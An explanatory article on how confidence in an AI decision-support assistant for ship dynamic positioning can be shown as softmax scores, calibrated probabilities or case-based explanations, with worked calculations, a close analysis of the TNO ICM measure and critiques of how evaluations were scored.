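# Ways of explaining an AI model's confidence: similar past cases, softmax scores and calibrated probabilities

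## What an operator needs to know about a model's confidence

In AI systems that advise people, confidence is the system's estimate of how likely a particular output is to be correct. Designers can show it as the model's raw score, as a probability corrected against the model's track record, or as a count of similar past cases and their outcomes. The operator, the person who supervises or uses the system, then decides whether to follow the advice. These forms are calculated differently and justify different conclusions.

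### A ship, a forecast and three explanations

Dynamic positioning uses a computer to control a floating vessel's propellers and thrusters so that the vessel stays over one spot or on a set path. Drilling rigs, shuttle tankers, diving-support vessels and cable layers depend on it. The computer uses the vessel's position and heading, the wind and the current to set the power and angle of each thruster. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) describes an operator who has little to do while everything works. But a sensor may give a false position, or a thruster may lose power, and the operator has to notice before the vessel drifts off. Attention to a steady display fades quickly. An operator who takes over late must first work out what state the ship is in, and there may be no time for that if the ship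 is close to another platform.

Warning signs are often weak. In *When seconds count*, Gutierrez (2026), a senior dynamic positioning operator, recalls a cargo operation in worsening weather. The vessel stayed within its position limits, but thruster load crept upward and one satellite reference occasionally degraded. Neither sign alone was reason enough to stop, but together they suggested a shrinking margin, and the crew scaled back the operation shortly before conditions got worse.

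Researchers at the Dutch organisation TNO worked with an assistant for this job. *ICM* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes one version, in which a neural network predicts how far the ship will have drifted fifteen minutes from now: less than 5 metres, 5 to 10 metres, or more than 10. The assistant uses that prediction to advise the operator either to stay at the workstation or to do other work elsewhere. An operator who leaves just before a drift risks damage to property and, in some operations, loss of life. *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* (van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same group, gives the example of an oil tanker that ruptures its connection to a rig and spills its cargo. Staying needlessly does much less harm, but the assistant is only worth installing if operators trust its advice enough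 to follow it.

Suppose one evening the assistant predicts a drift of less than 5 metres and advises the operator that it is safe to leave. The table gives three explanations that could accompany this advice, using invented figures.

| Format | On the screen | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | Under 5 m: 0.97. From 5 to 10 m: 0.02. Over 10 m: 0.01. | The network scores "under 5 m" far above the other answers. |
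| Calibrated probability | Under 5 m: 80% likely to be correct. | Among outputs given 80%, about 80 in 100 are correct. |
| Case-based explanation | Of 20 similar past situations, the ship stayed within 5 m in 16 and drifted further in 4. | The most similar situations on file ended this way. |

For the same prediction, a network can have a softmax score of 0.97, a calibrated probability of 80%, and a record of 16 correct predictions in 20 similar past cases. Which figure the operator sees can change what they do. Suppose being away during a drift is ten times as bad as wasting a quarter of an hour at the desk. Leaving is then worthwhile only if the advice is more than ten times as likely to be right as wrong, which means a probability above about 91%. An operator who mistakes the softmax score for a probability would leave, while one who sees either of the other figures would stay.

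"Correct in 8 of 10 cases like this" is a frequency statement, which expresses a confidence value as a count. It looks like a case-based explanation, but there may be no stored cases for the operator to inspect.

### Confidence in a single output

The ship's prediction model is a classifier, a program that takes an input (here the readings on wind, waves, position and thrusters) and picks one answer from a fixed list (here the three bands of drift). It learns its rule from examples with known answers. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains that a typical classifier returns a number for every possible answer. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the answer with the largest number becomes the prediction. In many neural networks, a final step called softmax produces these numbers, so they are called softmax scores. They have the form of probabilities, but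 only a comparison with outcomes can show whether answers scored at 0.97 are correct 97 times in 100.

An operator might ask instead for the model's overall accuracy, the share of all its predictions that are correct. This is useful for deciding whether to buy the assistant, but much less so for deciding whether to leave the desk tonight. If a model was right in 890 of 900 predictions made in calm weather and 70 of 100 made in a rising wind, its overall accuracy is 96%. An operator facing a rising wind needs the 70% figure, which can't be worked out from the overall accuracy.

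In their 2018 paper, Van der Waa and colleagues point out that developers use accuracy and related measures to assess a model on a set of known situations, and that a high value does not show how likely a single output is to be correct. In their 2020 paper, they extend this criticism to the other common confidence measures. They suspect that these measures describe a model's performance to its developer, whereas an operator needs to know how confident the system is in one piece of advice. That seems right for accuracy, which is the same for every output. It is less obviously right for a probability that varies from one output to the next, provided that the probability is a good one.

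### Calibration and overconfidence

A good confidence value is mainly one that is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of outputs that turn out correct. In Pavlovic's example, if a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. Likewise, if a classifier makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.7 and seven are correct, it is calibrated at that level. Full calibration requires this match at every level from 0 to 1. A calibrated probability is a confidence value that developers have adjusted to achieve this match, using methods described in the next section.

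A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. The ship's network would be overconfident if only about 80% of its outputs with scores near 0.97 were correct. One of the measures in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) penalises a model only where its confidence is higher than its accuracy. The direction of the error matters to the operator because an underconfident assistant wastes time, while an overconfident one can lead people to leave when they should stay.

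Van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx (2018), in *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure*, attribute high scores for wrong answers to a trade-off in training, in which the model improves on the data set as a whole but becomes very confident in some wrong outputs. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that large models can memorise their training data and become more confident as a result. The review adds that this explanation is incomplete, because some quite small and simple classifiers are overconfident even with plenty of data, and some recent networks are among the best calibrated. Softmax scores are therefore not inherently overconfident, but somebody has to check their calibration.

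A model's confidence can also be calibrated without being informative. It helps the operator decide only if it is lower when the advice is wrong than when it is right. *h-calibration* (2025) treats accuracy and calibration as two complementary criteria, and Pavlovic illustrates the difference with a set of ten pictures, seven of them of cats. A model that answers "cat" every time, with a confidence of 0.7, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which pictures show cats. Similarly, an assistant on a ship might stay within 5 metres in 95 of every 100 quarter-hours. If its screen always showed "under 5 m, 95%", the figure would be correct, but the operator would never get a warning.

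Two further limits of calibration affect the choice of format. First, calibration in the common sense covers only the top answer, and Pavlovic points out that two outputs with the same top value can differ in the rest. If a model puts 80% on a drift of "under 5 m", it matters to the operator whether the other 20% is on 5 to 10 metres or on something larger. Second, calibration describes a group of outputs, so no single evening can confirm or refute an 80%, and the group may combine cases with different accuracy. If half the outputs marked 80% come from calm weather, where 95% are correct, and half from squalls, where 65% are, the 80% is accurate for the whole group but too low for calm weather and too high for squalls.

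A case-based explanation addresses this last problem by narrowing the group to situations like the present one. It draws them from a case memory, a stored set of past inputs with known correct answers, and uses a similarity function to measure how alike two cases are. Narrowing the group leaves fewer cases to judge from. Sixteen cases out of 20 and four out of five both come to 80%, but the smaller count is much weaker evidence. The explanation's usefulness also depends on the similarity function. Van der Waa and colleagues want the function to match how the operator thinks about similarity and also fit the structure of the data, and they accept that the two may conflict. If the function ignores a failing thruster, the cases on the screen may resemble tonight in other ways but come from times when every thruster worked.

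Gutierrez's rule for position sensors is to keep asking, "Does this information make operational sense?" An operator can ask that about a list of similar past situations by looking through them, but it is hard to judge a confidence score of 0.97 the same way.

### Four things that studies measure

Whether any of this helps people is a question for studies with people, and such studies measure four different things.

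Preferences are the simplest data to collect. Researchers show participants several formats and ask them to choose, rank or rate them. The answers show what people want on the screen, which affects whether they will accept a system at all.

Self-rated understanding is a person's answer to a question such as "How well do you understand where this number comes from?", usually given on a short numerical scale. It measures how well people feel they understand, but cannot by itself establish whether that feeling is accurate.

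Testing understanding requires an answer that someone else can mark. Participants may explain a confidence measure in their own words while an expert judges the explanation. In their interviews with ship operators, discussed in a later section, van der Waa and colleagues recorded participants' ratings of their own understanding alongside ratings by an interviewer and a machine-learning expert, so that the two could be compared. A more demanding method is the transfer test, also called a simulatability test, in which people must state what the system would do, or how confident it would be, in a situation they have not seen. On the ship, a researcher might show an operator a dozen evenings with the assistant's confidence for each, then describe a new one with a westerly gale and a bow thruster out of service, and ask whether confidence will be high or low. Remembering the examples is not enough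 to answer this, so the operator needs some idea of how the system arrives at its confidence values.

The ship's owner presumably cares most about the quality of decisions. The usual standard is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that definitions vary, but most include both parts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) splits decisions into four kinds, which look as follows when the system advises that the operator may leave.

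| | The advice is correct | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows it | Leaves, and the ship holds position | Leaves, and the ship drifts (over-reliance) |
| Operator overrules it | Stays for nothing (under-reliance) | Stays, and is there for the drift |

Both columns are necessary. Suppose the assistant advises 100 times that it is safe to leave, and is right 90 times. An operator who always follows the advice makes 90 correct decisions and catches none of the ten errors. A second operator overrules the advice 18 times, eight times rightly and ten times needlessly, and so makes 88 correct decisions. If a needless stay counts as one unit of harm and a missed drift as ten, the first operator's errors total 100 units and the second's total 30. A study that reports only how often people chose correctly would therefore rank these two operators in the wrong order for this ship.

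Reliance also differs from trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. A person may distrust a system but have to use it, or trust it so much that they follow its wrong advice. Agreement does not prove reliance either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a person whose answer matches the system's may have reached it alone. One remedy is to record people's decisions before and after they see the advice.

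### Why the measures can disagree

A format can do well on one of these measures and badly on another because they measure different things. People may prefer a format because it looks precise or resembles what they expect of sophisticated equipment, whether or not they could explain it. A short, fluent sentence can also make readers feel that they understand it well, because nothing in it shows them what they have missed. The gap in their understanding appears only when someone asks them to make a prediction about a new case.

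Understanding how a confidence value is produced also doesn't guarantee good decisions. An operator could learn exactly how the system counts similar past cases, pass every transfer test, and still decide badly because the case memory contains hardly any storms. The operator would then correctly predict a confidence value that is itself wrong. Another operator, with no idea how developers calibrated a probability, can decide well by staying at the desk whenever it falls below 91%. That operator would fail a question about the method and might well dislike the display.

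Even an accurate and well-understood confidence value may not change decisions if it only repeats what the operator already knows. An experienced operator, for example, will often stay at the desk in a rising gale without prompting. The display is useful when the operator would otherwise have judged wrongly. A format that raises confidence in all advice alike will lead operators to follow the advice more often in both columns of the table, resulting in fewer needless stays but more missed drifts. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the assistant is wrong and on what lies downwind of the ship.

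## How the three kinds of confidence are computed

The following example illustrates all the calculations with a single prediction, again using invented figures. To keep the arithmetic short, it merges the ship's three bands of drift into two, "under 5 m" and "5 m or more". The network predicts "under 5 m", and the assistant advises the operator that it is safe to leave.

### Softmax scores

The network's last layer produces one raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. A logit can be positive or negative and has no unit. Tonight the logits are 2.2 for "under 5 m" and 0 for "5 m or more". Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides it by the total, which makes the results add up to 1:

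softmax score of an answer = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all answers

Here exp(2.2) is 9.03 and exp(0) is 1, so "under 5 m" scores 9.03 ÷ 10.03, or 0.90, and "5 m or more" scores 0.10. The scores depend only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 5.2 and 3, or −4.8 and −7, would give the same result.

This formula doesn't take into account how often the network has been right, which affects the scores only indirectly, through training. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called the negative log-likelihood, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the score on the true answer. A score of 0.90 on the true answer gives a penalty of 0.105. If the gap between the logits doubles to 4.4, the score rises to 0.988 and the penalty falls to 0.012. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network which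 already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can keep lowering the penalty just by becoming more confident. In a 110-layer image classifier, they saw the error rate on new images fall from 29% to 27% late in training while the penalty on those images got worse, because the scores had become worse probabilities.

Developers can counter this during training. Label smoothing, for example, lowers the target for the true answer to slightly below 1. At a common setting with two answers, the target is 0.975, so training no longer pushes the score above that. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared several such methods in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* and found that none consistently beat ordinary training once the scores were also corrected afterwards. Correcting scores after training is often easier too, because it leaves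 the trained network unchanged.

### Correcting the scores

Every correction method needs held-out data, meaning examples with known answers that the network did not train on. Suppose the developers held out 1,000 quarter-hours. The network produced the same logits as tonight in 100 of them, and it was right in 75 of those 100. A calibrated probability for tonight's output should then be 75%.

Platt scaling feeds the logit into an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

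calibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × logit + b)))

With two answers, the logit in this formula is the difference between their raw values, which is 2.2 tonight. The developers choose the a and b that give the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out data. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, tonight's probability is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.1)), or 0.75. The number b shifts every output towards one of the answers, which helps if the network chooses "under 5 m" too often. Setting b to −0.3 would lower tonight's probability to 0.69.

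Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single adjustable number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the logits 2.2 and 0 become 1.1 and 0, and the score for "under 5 m" falls from 0.90 to 0.75. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A very high temperature makes all the scores nearly equal, and one near 0 pushes the top answer's score towards 1. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the network's chosen answer and its accuracy stay the same. With two answers, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a equal to 1 ÷ T and b fixed at 0. Unlike basic Platt scaling, it works unchanged for any number of answers.

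Temperature scaling uses the temperature that minimises the average penalty on the held-out data. On the 100 outputs like tonight's, the average penalty is 0.655 at a confidence of 0.90, 0.562 at 0.75 and 0.612 at 0.60. It is lowest where confidence equals the share of correct outputs, so minimising it moves the scores towards calibration. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes temperature scaling as arguably the most common calibration method, and adds that the best temperature is typically above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident.

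However, the same temperature applies to every output. A temperature of 2 also turns a score of 0.988 into 0.90, whether or not 90% of such outputs are correct. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function from scores to probabilities, requiring only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose that the network was right in 70 of 100 held-out outputs scored around 0.80, 66 of 100 around 0.85 and 75 of 100 around 0.90. Because accuracy falls between the first two groups, the method pools them. Scores of 0.80 and 0.85 both become 68%, and 0.90 becomes 75%. With little held-out data, some of these steps will be due to chance.

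### Measuring the error that remains

To check a model's calibration, developers sort its outputs into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were correct. The uncorrected ship network's 1,000 held-out outputs might look like this.

| Softmax score | Outputs | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 200 | 0.60 | 58% | 0.02 |
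| 0.70 to 0.85 | 300 | 0.78 | 69% | 0.09 |
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 500 | 0.90 | 75% | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram shows where in the confidence range the errors lie, which is why *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) includes diagrams alongside its summary figures. But as Guo and colleagues note, it does not show how many outputs each band contains, so a large gap may involve only a few outputs.

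Expected calibration error reduces the table to one number. It averages the gaps, weighting each by its band's share of the outputs:

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of outputs in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

For the ship this is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.11. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any band. Here it is 0.15.

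The result depends partly on how the developers draw the bands. For example, half the outputs in a band might have a confidence of 0.70 and be correct 80% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.80 and are correct 70% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the measured gap is zero. Putting the two halves in separate bands reveals a gap of 0.10 in each. Roschewitz and colleagues list this dependence as a major limitation of the measure, and add that the measure is unreliable on small test sets.

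The ship's screen that always shows 95% would also have a calibration error of zero. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) also uses the Brier score, which can distinguish such a screen from a more useful one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened, and lower is better. The screen that always shows 95% scores 0.048. Another assistant might show 99% on nine evenings out of ten and 59% on the tenth, and be right exactly that often in each case. Its calibration error is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.033 because it separates the doubtful evenings from the safe ones.

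### Why calibration applies to groups and familiar data

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by a condition that must hold for every confidence value p between 0 and 1:

probability that the output is correct, given that its confidence is p = p

Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy only on average across all inputs given the same confidence, so a calibrated 75% can still be too low for calm weather and too high for squalls. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't correct this because they use only the network's scores.

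The same limitation explains why calibration can fail in new conditions. A temperature of 2 reflects how overconfident the network was on one set of held-out data, and Guo and colleagues assume that later inputs come from the same source. Suppose the developers calibrate the assistant in the North Sea and the owner then sends the ship to a coast with a long ocean swell. The network may still produce logits of 2.2 and 0 there but be right only 55% of the time. The screen will keep showing 75% until someone collects outcomes from the new coast. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by distorting images more and more strongly. With temperature scaling, the calibration error was low for slight distortions and rose significantly as the distortions grew.

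Roschewitz and colleagues found a remedy that works surprisingly well for a single model. They added images unrelated to the task to the calibration set, amounting to about a tenth of its size, which presumably makes the corrections more cautious. This improved calibration on data from new sources, such as a different hospital scanner, but often worsened it on familiar data. On a ship, a similar remedy might make the assistant safer off a new coast but keep operators at the desk unnecessarily in home waters.

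They also tested density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature for each input according to its distance from the nearest known examples. The results were mixed, but the method makes calibration depend on similarity to earlier inputs, which is also the starting point of case-based methods.

### The four steps of ICM

ICM is a case-based confidence measure that van der Waa and colleagues developed at TNO. ICM stood for "intuitive certainty measure" or "intuitive confidence measure" in their 2018 papers and for "interpretable confidence measure" in 2020. It runs alongside the prediction model and needs only the input and the model's advice, so it works with any kind of classifier. The 2020 version calculates confidence in four steps: update, select, separate and compute.

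In the update step, the software adds recent cases to a fixed-size case memory. It can add a case only once the true answer is available, which takes fifteen minutes on the ship. The 2020 examples use a simple queue, in which each new case replaces the oldest. A queue of 1,000 quarter-hours covers about ten days, so it would no longer contain cases from a storm two weeks ago.

The 2018 design by Van der Waa and colleagues stores cases more selectively. The software is more likely to store a case if some time has passed since the last addition, if the case is unlike those already in the memory, or if few stored cases have the same true answer. This helps to keep rare storms in the memory, but the mix of outcomes there can then differ from the mix at sea. If the memory contains as many drifts as quiet spells, drifting will look more common than it is, and confidence in a prediction of "under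 5 m" will be too low.

In the selection step, the software picks the stored cases relevant to the present input, usually the k nearest according to the similarity function. A simple function is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. Suppose an earlier evening differs from tonight by 3 m/s in wind speed and 0.8 m in wave height. Dividing each difference by the typical spread of that reading, here 5 m/s and 1 m, gives 0.6 and 0.8, so the distance is the square root of 0.6² + 0.8², or 1. Unless the developers handle compass directions specially, winds from 359° and 1° will count as 358° apart instead of 2°.

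The separation step splits the selected cases by their true answers. Cases whose true answer matches the current advice support it, and the rest oppose it. Tonight the advice is "under 5 m", so every similar evening on which the ship stayed within 5 metres supports it.

The last step computes the confidence. In the 2018 formula, each stored case has a weight that shrinks with its distance d from the present input:

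weight = exp(−d² ÷ (2 × width²))

confidence = total weight of supporting cases ÷ total weight of all cases

The weighting is Gaussian, or bell-shaped, and its width determines how quickly a case loses influence with distance. The result ranges from 0, when every stored case counts against the advice, to 1, when every case supports it.

The 2020 version measures the surplus of evidence for or against the advice on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means that the evidence is evenly balanced, and −0.5 means that the surplus against the advice equals half of all the evidence. If supporting cases have 60% of the weight, the 2018 confidence is 0.60 and the 2020 confidence is 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.20. That 0.20 does not mean that the advice has a 20% chance of being right.

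### A count of six in eight, and a confidence of 0.60

Suppose the software selects eight similar past evenings. The ship stayed within 5 metres on six of them and drifted further on two, but those two are the most similar to tonight. A width of 1 gives the following weights.

| Past evenings | True answer | Distance from tonight | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Under 5 m | 1.0 | 1.213 |
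| 2 | Under 5 m | 1.2 | 0.974 |
| 2 | Under 5 m | 1.5 | 0.649 |
| 1 | 5 m or more | 0.2 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 5 m or more | 0.4 | 0.923 |

The supporting cases have a total weight of 2.836 out of 4.739, so the confidence is about 0.60, or 0.20 on the 2020 scale. The explanation that van der Waa and colleagues propose for users is a sentence template with gaps for the figures. Filled in for tonight, it would read:

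> I am 0.20 confident that "under 5 m" will be correct, based on 8 past cases judged similar to tonight. This advice was correct in 6 of those cases and incorrect in the other 2.

Six out of eight is 75%, but weighting the cases by distance gives 60%. Most readers will assume that the counts explain the confidence and will miss the effect of the distances. This difference can affect a decision. If a missed drift were only twice as bad as a needless stay, leaving would be worthwhile above a probability of 67%, so the count would favor leaving and the weighted value would favor staying.

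The weighted value is the better guide if the two closest evenings are in fact most like tonight, for instance because the same thruster was weak on both. If they only appear closest because of how the developers scaled the readings, the plain count may be better. A designer could let the operator judge by listing the cases in order of similarity and stating that the two closest both ended in a drift. The 2020 paper suggests a similar display, a chart that shows the selected cases and their weights.

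The width has a large effect as well. With the same eight evenings, a width of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.20 on the 2018 scale, a width of 1 gives 0.60 and a width of 2 gives 0.71. As the width grows, the value approaches the plain count of 0.75. As it shrinks, the nearest case decides almost alone. Van der Waa and colleagues describe three versions of ICM that handle this differently:

| Version | How it treats the selected cases | Tonight |
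|---|---|---|
| ICM-1 | Gives each the same weight: (supporting − opposing) ÷ k | (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.5 |
| ICM-2 | Weights them by distance, with the width set by the next-nearest case outside the selection | Closer to the plain count |
| ICM-3 | Weights them by distance, with the width set by how close the selected cases are on average | Closer to the example above |

For ICM-1, the sentence and the number agree, because six cases against two gives 0.5 on the new scale. ICM-2's width is always at least the distance to the furthest selected case, so no selected case loses much of its weight. ICM-3's width depends on how crowded the memory is around the present input. In the example, the eight distances average exactly 1, which is the width used in the table.

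Dividing by total weight can also produce high confidence when nothing in the memory resembles the present input. Suppose the closest supporting case is at a distance of 5 and the only other case, an opposing one, is at 6. Both weights are tiny, but the supporting one is about 245 times as large, so the confidence comes out above 0.99, even though neither past evening was anything like tonight. Van der Waa and colleagues state in their 2018 workshop paper that the confidence will be unknown or uniform in this situation, depending on how the designer presents it, but the formula alone doesn't produce either result. The designer therefore has to add a separate check on distance, or the case-based measure will be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions too.

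### Correct advice and a correct model

The words "was correct" in the template are also misleading. The formula counts the evenings on which tonight's advice would have been correct, whatever the assistant advised at the time, but the wording suggests that the assistant gave this advice on those six evenings and was right.

The papers describe ICM in two ways. The abstract of the 2018 conference paper presents ICM as an estimate of certainty "based on errors it made in the past", where "it" is the prediction model, and the workshop paper gives the example of low confidence due to "past outputs that proved to be incorrect". But both papers also explain the calculation as a comparison between the present output and the true answers of earlier cases, which is what the formula computes. Each record in the conference paper's data set includes the model's output at the time, but the formula never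 uses it. The 2020 memory stores only inputs and true answers.

The two descriptions can lead to very different figures. Suppose the memory holds ten evenings equally similar to tonight, and someone has also kept the assistant's old advice.

| | Assistant had predicted "under 5 m" | Assistant had predicted "5 m or more" |
|---|---|---|
| Ship stayed under 5 m | 1 | 7 |
| Ship drifted 5 m or more | 2 | 0 |

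Tonight the assistant again predicts "under 5 m". The ship stayed within 5 metres on eight of the ten evenings, so the case-based confidence is 80%. But the assistant was right on only one of the ten, and only one of its three predictions of "under 5 m" was correct. An operator who read that the advice "was correct" in eight cases would wrongly think that the assistant had a good record in such conditions.

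The 80% may still be a sensible estimate for tonight if the ten evenings really are like this one, because their outcomes are informative whatever the assistant predicted for them. But the figure doesn't measure how often the assistant's predictions were right.

The measure can also be too low. Imagine ten similar evenings, five with a drift and five without, on which the network was right every time because it detected a change in thruster load that has little effect on the similarity function. The case-based confidence is still 50%. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge in the conference paper that ICM gives lower certainty near the boundary between two answers even where the model classifies both sides correctly. They think this reflects how much the learned boundary might vary, which is reasonable when data are scarce but less so when the model has a long record of getting such cases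 right.

The two ways of counting agree when the model gave tonight's answer to every selected case, which is likely if the cases are very close together and far from any boundary. A measure based on the model's errors would need to store the model's past advice and compare it with the outcomes. It would also need cases the model had not trained on, because a network is usually more accurate on its training data than on new cases. ICM uses only true answers, so it avoids this problem and can start with the training set as its memory.

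### Four desired properties

Van der Waa and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that a confidence measure should have four properties. It should be accurate, meaning high when the advice proves correct and low when it doesn't. It should be predictable, rising steadily with evidence for the advice and falling with evidence against it. It should be transparent, so that users can understand the method fairly easily, and explainable, so that the system can justify each value. They assess five families of existing measures, find that none has all four properties, and propose ICM as a measure that does.

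| Type of measure | Accurate | Predictable | Transparent | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance, such as accuracy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raw model scores, such as softmax | Yes | No | No | No |
| Corrected scores, such as Platt scaling | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Models that output probabilities by design | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Votes among several models | Yes | No | No | Yes |

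These are the researchers' own judgements, based on earlier literature. The "yes" for the accuracy of softmax is a little surprising, because in the 2018 workshop paper the group preferred ICM partly because such scores were inaccurate. Their 2020 definition of accuracy may partly explain the change. They count a confidence value as accurate if it is zero or above for correct advice, or below zero for incorrect advice, so values of 0.01 and 0.99 are equally accurate when the advice is right. A measure can therefore be highly accurate in this sense and still be poorly calibrated. As with a softmax score, an ICM value of 0.60 can be treated as a 60% probability only if someone has checked it against outcomes. Developers could also use isotonic regression to correct ICM values, as they can with softmax scores.

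ICM-1, the simplest version of ICM, can also be unpredictable. With two selected cases, it can show only −1, 0 or 1, and it jumps between these values when a small change in the wind causes a different evening to be selected. The researchers criticise voting methods for changing in steps like this, and ICM-1 is in effect a vote among stored cases. ICM-2 and ICM-3 change more smoothly, but the user has to understand a distance-based weighting, which is harder to explain than a count.

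Some methods of correcting scores also provide an explanation for them. Histogram binning, which Guo and colleagues describe as a simple calibration method, sorts held-out outputs into bands by score and replaces each score with the share of correct outcomes in its band. The ship's screen could show that of 500 earlier outputs with scores above 0.85, 375 were correct. This is also an explanation from past cases, with closeness of score as the similarity function. Unlike ICM, it shows how often the model was right. However, those 500 outputs may come from very different kinds of weather, so an operator would learn little from looking through them.

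ICM's claim to all four properties is most convincing when a few readings and a simple distance measure are enough to find cases that really are similar. They may not be enough for images, where two pictures of the same object can differ in almost every pixel. Developers can instead train a neural network to judge similarity, and van der Waa and colleagues cite several such methods that fit their framework. The system can still show the selected cases, so it keeps one form of explanation. But a network that nobody can interpret now selects them, so the user can't see why they were chosen, and a small change in the input may alter the selection unexpectedly. The researchers accept that a learned similarity function may improve accuracy but make the system less transparent and predictable, and that users who don't understand the function may refuse to adopt the system.

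### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which van der Waa and colleagues consider closely related to ICM, gives a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In a common version, the developers take the network's softmax score for the true answer in each held-out case and find the level that about 95% of those scores reach. For a new input, the set includes every answer that scores at least that high. If the level is 0.08, tonight's scores of 0.90 and 0.10 put both "under 5 m" and "5 m or more" in the set, so the assistant can't rule out a drift. If the scores were 0.97 and 0.03, the set would contain only "under 5 m". The 95% guarantee holds on average over many inputs from the same source as the held-out data, but not necessarily for squalls in particular or for the ship's first week off a new coast.

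## Tests on data, without people

Researchers can test the confidence value behind an explanation without showing the explanation to anyone. They run the model on cases with known answers, calculate a confidence value for each output, and check these values against whether each output was correct. How much the test proves depends on how they score it.

### ICM against a logistic-regression model

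In their 2018 conference paper, van der Waa and colleagues compared ICM with a method that Park and colleagues published in 2016. That method feeds the gap between the model's two highest probabilities into a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the output is correct. Both methods used the same case memory.

Four of the five tests used artificial data. Each data set had 5,000 training points and 1,000 test points on a plane, with each point belonging to one of two classes. The researchers varied how much the classes overlapped and how many points were mislabelled. The classifier, a support vector machine, was right on 99%, 75%, 94.2% and 72.5% of the test points in the four sets. ICM scored higher than the logistic regression, but it did less well on the two sets with many mixed labels, where a point's neighbours are little help in predicting its label. The researchers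 also mapped both measures across the plane. Away from the training data, the logistic regression's values changed erratically, while ICM's were more predictable.

The fifth test used the ship task. The researchers simulated two years of a small vessel holding its position, using weather from a single North Sea buoy. They trained a neural network on 80% of the data, and it predicted the correct band of drift in 96.59% of the remaining cases. ICM again scored higher than the logistic regression, and the size of its memory made little difference once it held 20 cases.

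Twenty is surprisingly few for a task that involves wind, waves, current and several thrusters. The data may have made the task easier than it would be at sea. The buoy took readings three hours apart, and the researchers filled in values for every half-second between them, so long runs of cases were probably almost identical.

### What the scoring rule measures

Both papers give a point when confidence is above a threshold and the output is correct, or below the threshold and the output is wrong. The threshold is 0.5 in the 2018 paper and zero in the 2020 paper.

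Suppose the ship's assistant gives advice 100 times and is right 80 times. The table compares three screens, each showing a fixed confidence.

| Confidence shown | Points out of 100 | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 80 | 0.244 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 0.160 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 0.196 |

Only the second screen is calibrated, but the rule gives all three the same score. Its dividing line is also wrong for this operator, who should leave only if the advice is at least 91% likely to be right. A drop in confidence from 95% to 60% would keep the operator at the desk but would not change the score.

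The table also shows that a useless screen can score well. A screen that always showed high confidence would get a score equal to the model's accuracy, which was 96.59% on the 2018 ship data. Beating the logistic regression is therefore weak evidence unless ICM also beat this constant screen, and the paper does not make that comparison. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines the calibration of language models that grade other models' answers, relies mainly on the Brier score and a logarithmic penalty so that a constant, uninformative predictor cannot score well.

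### Heart disease, handwritten digits and the 87% figure

For their 2020 paper, van der Waa and colleagues tested ICM-3, the most elaborate of their three versions, on two standard data sets, one on diagnosing heart disease (76 test patients) and one of handwritten digits (450 test images). They compared it with Platt-scaled probabilities from a support vector machine, the share of votes in a random forest (a large group of decision trees) and the softmax scores of a neural network. Over ten runs, ICM-3 did about as well as each of them.

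The three rival measures are never negative, so they cannot express confidence that an answer is wrong. For these measures, the researchers instead gave a point for a wrong answer if the confidence was exactly zero. But the winning answer never scores zero, and with ten digits to choose from, its softmax score is at least 0.1. Unless the researchers rescaled the values first, each rival would have earned a point for every correct output and none for any wrong one, so its score would have equalled the model's accuracy. The caption to their chart fits this reading, because it describes ICM as "equally accurate as the model itself".

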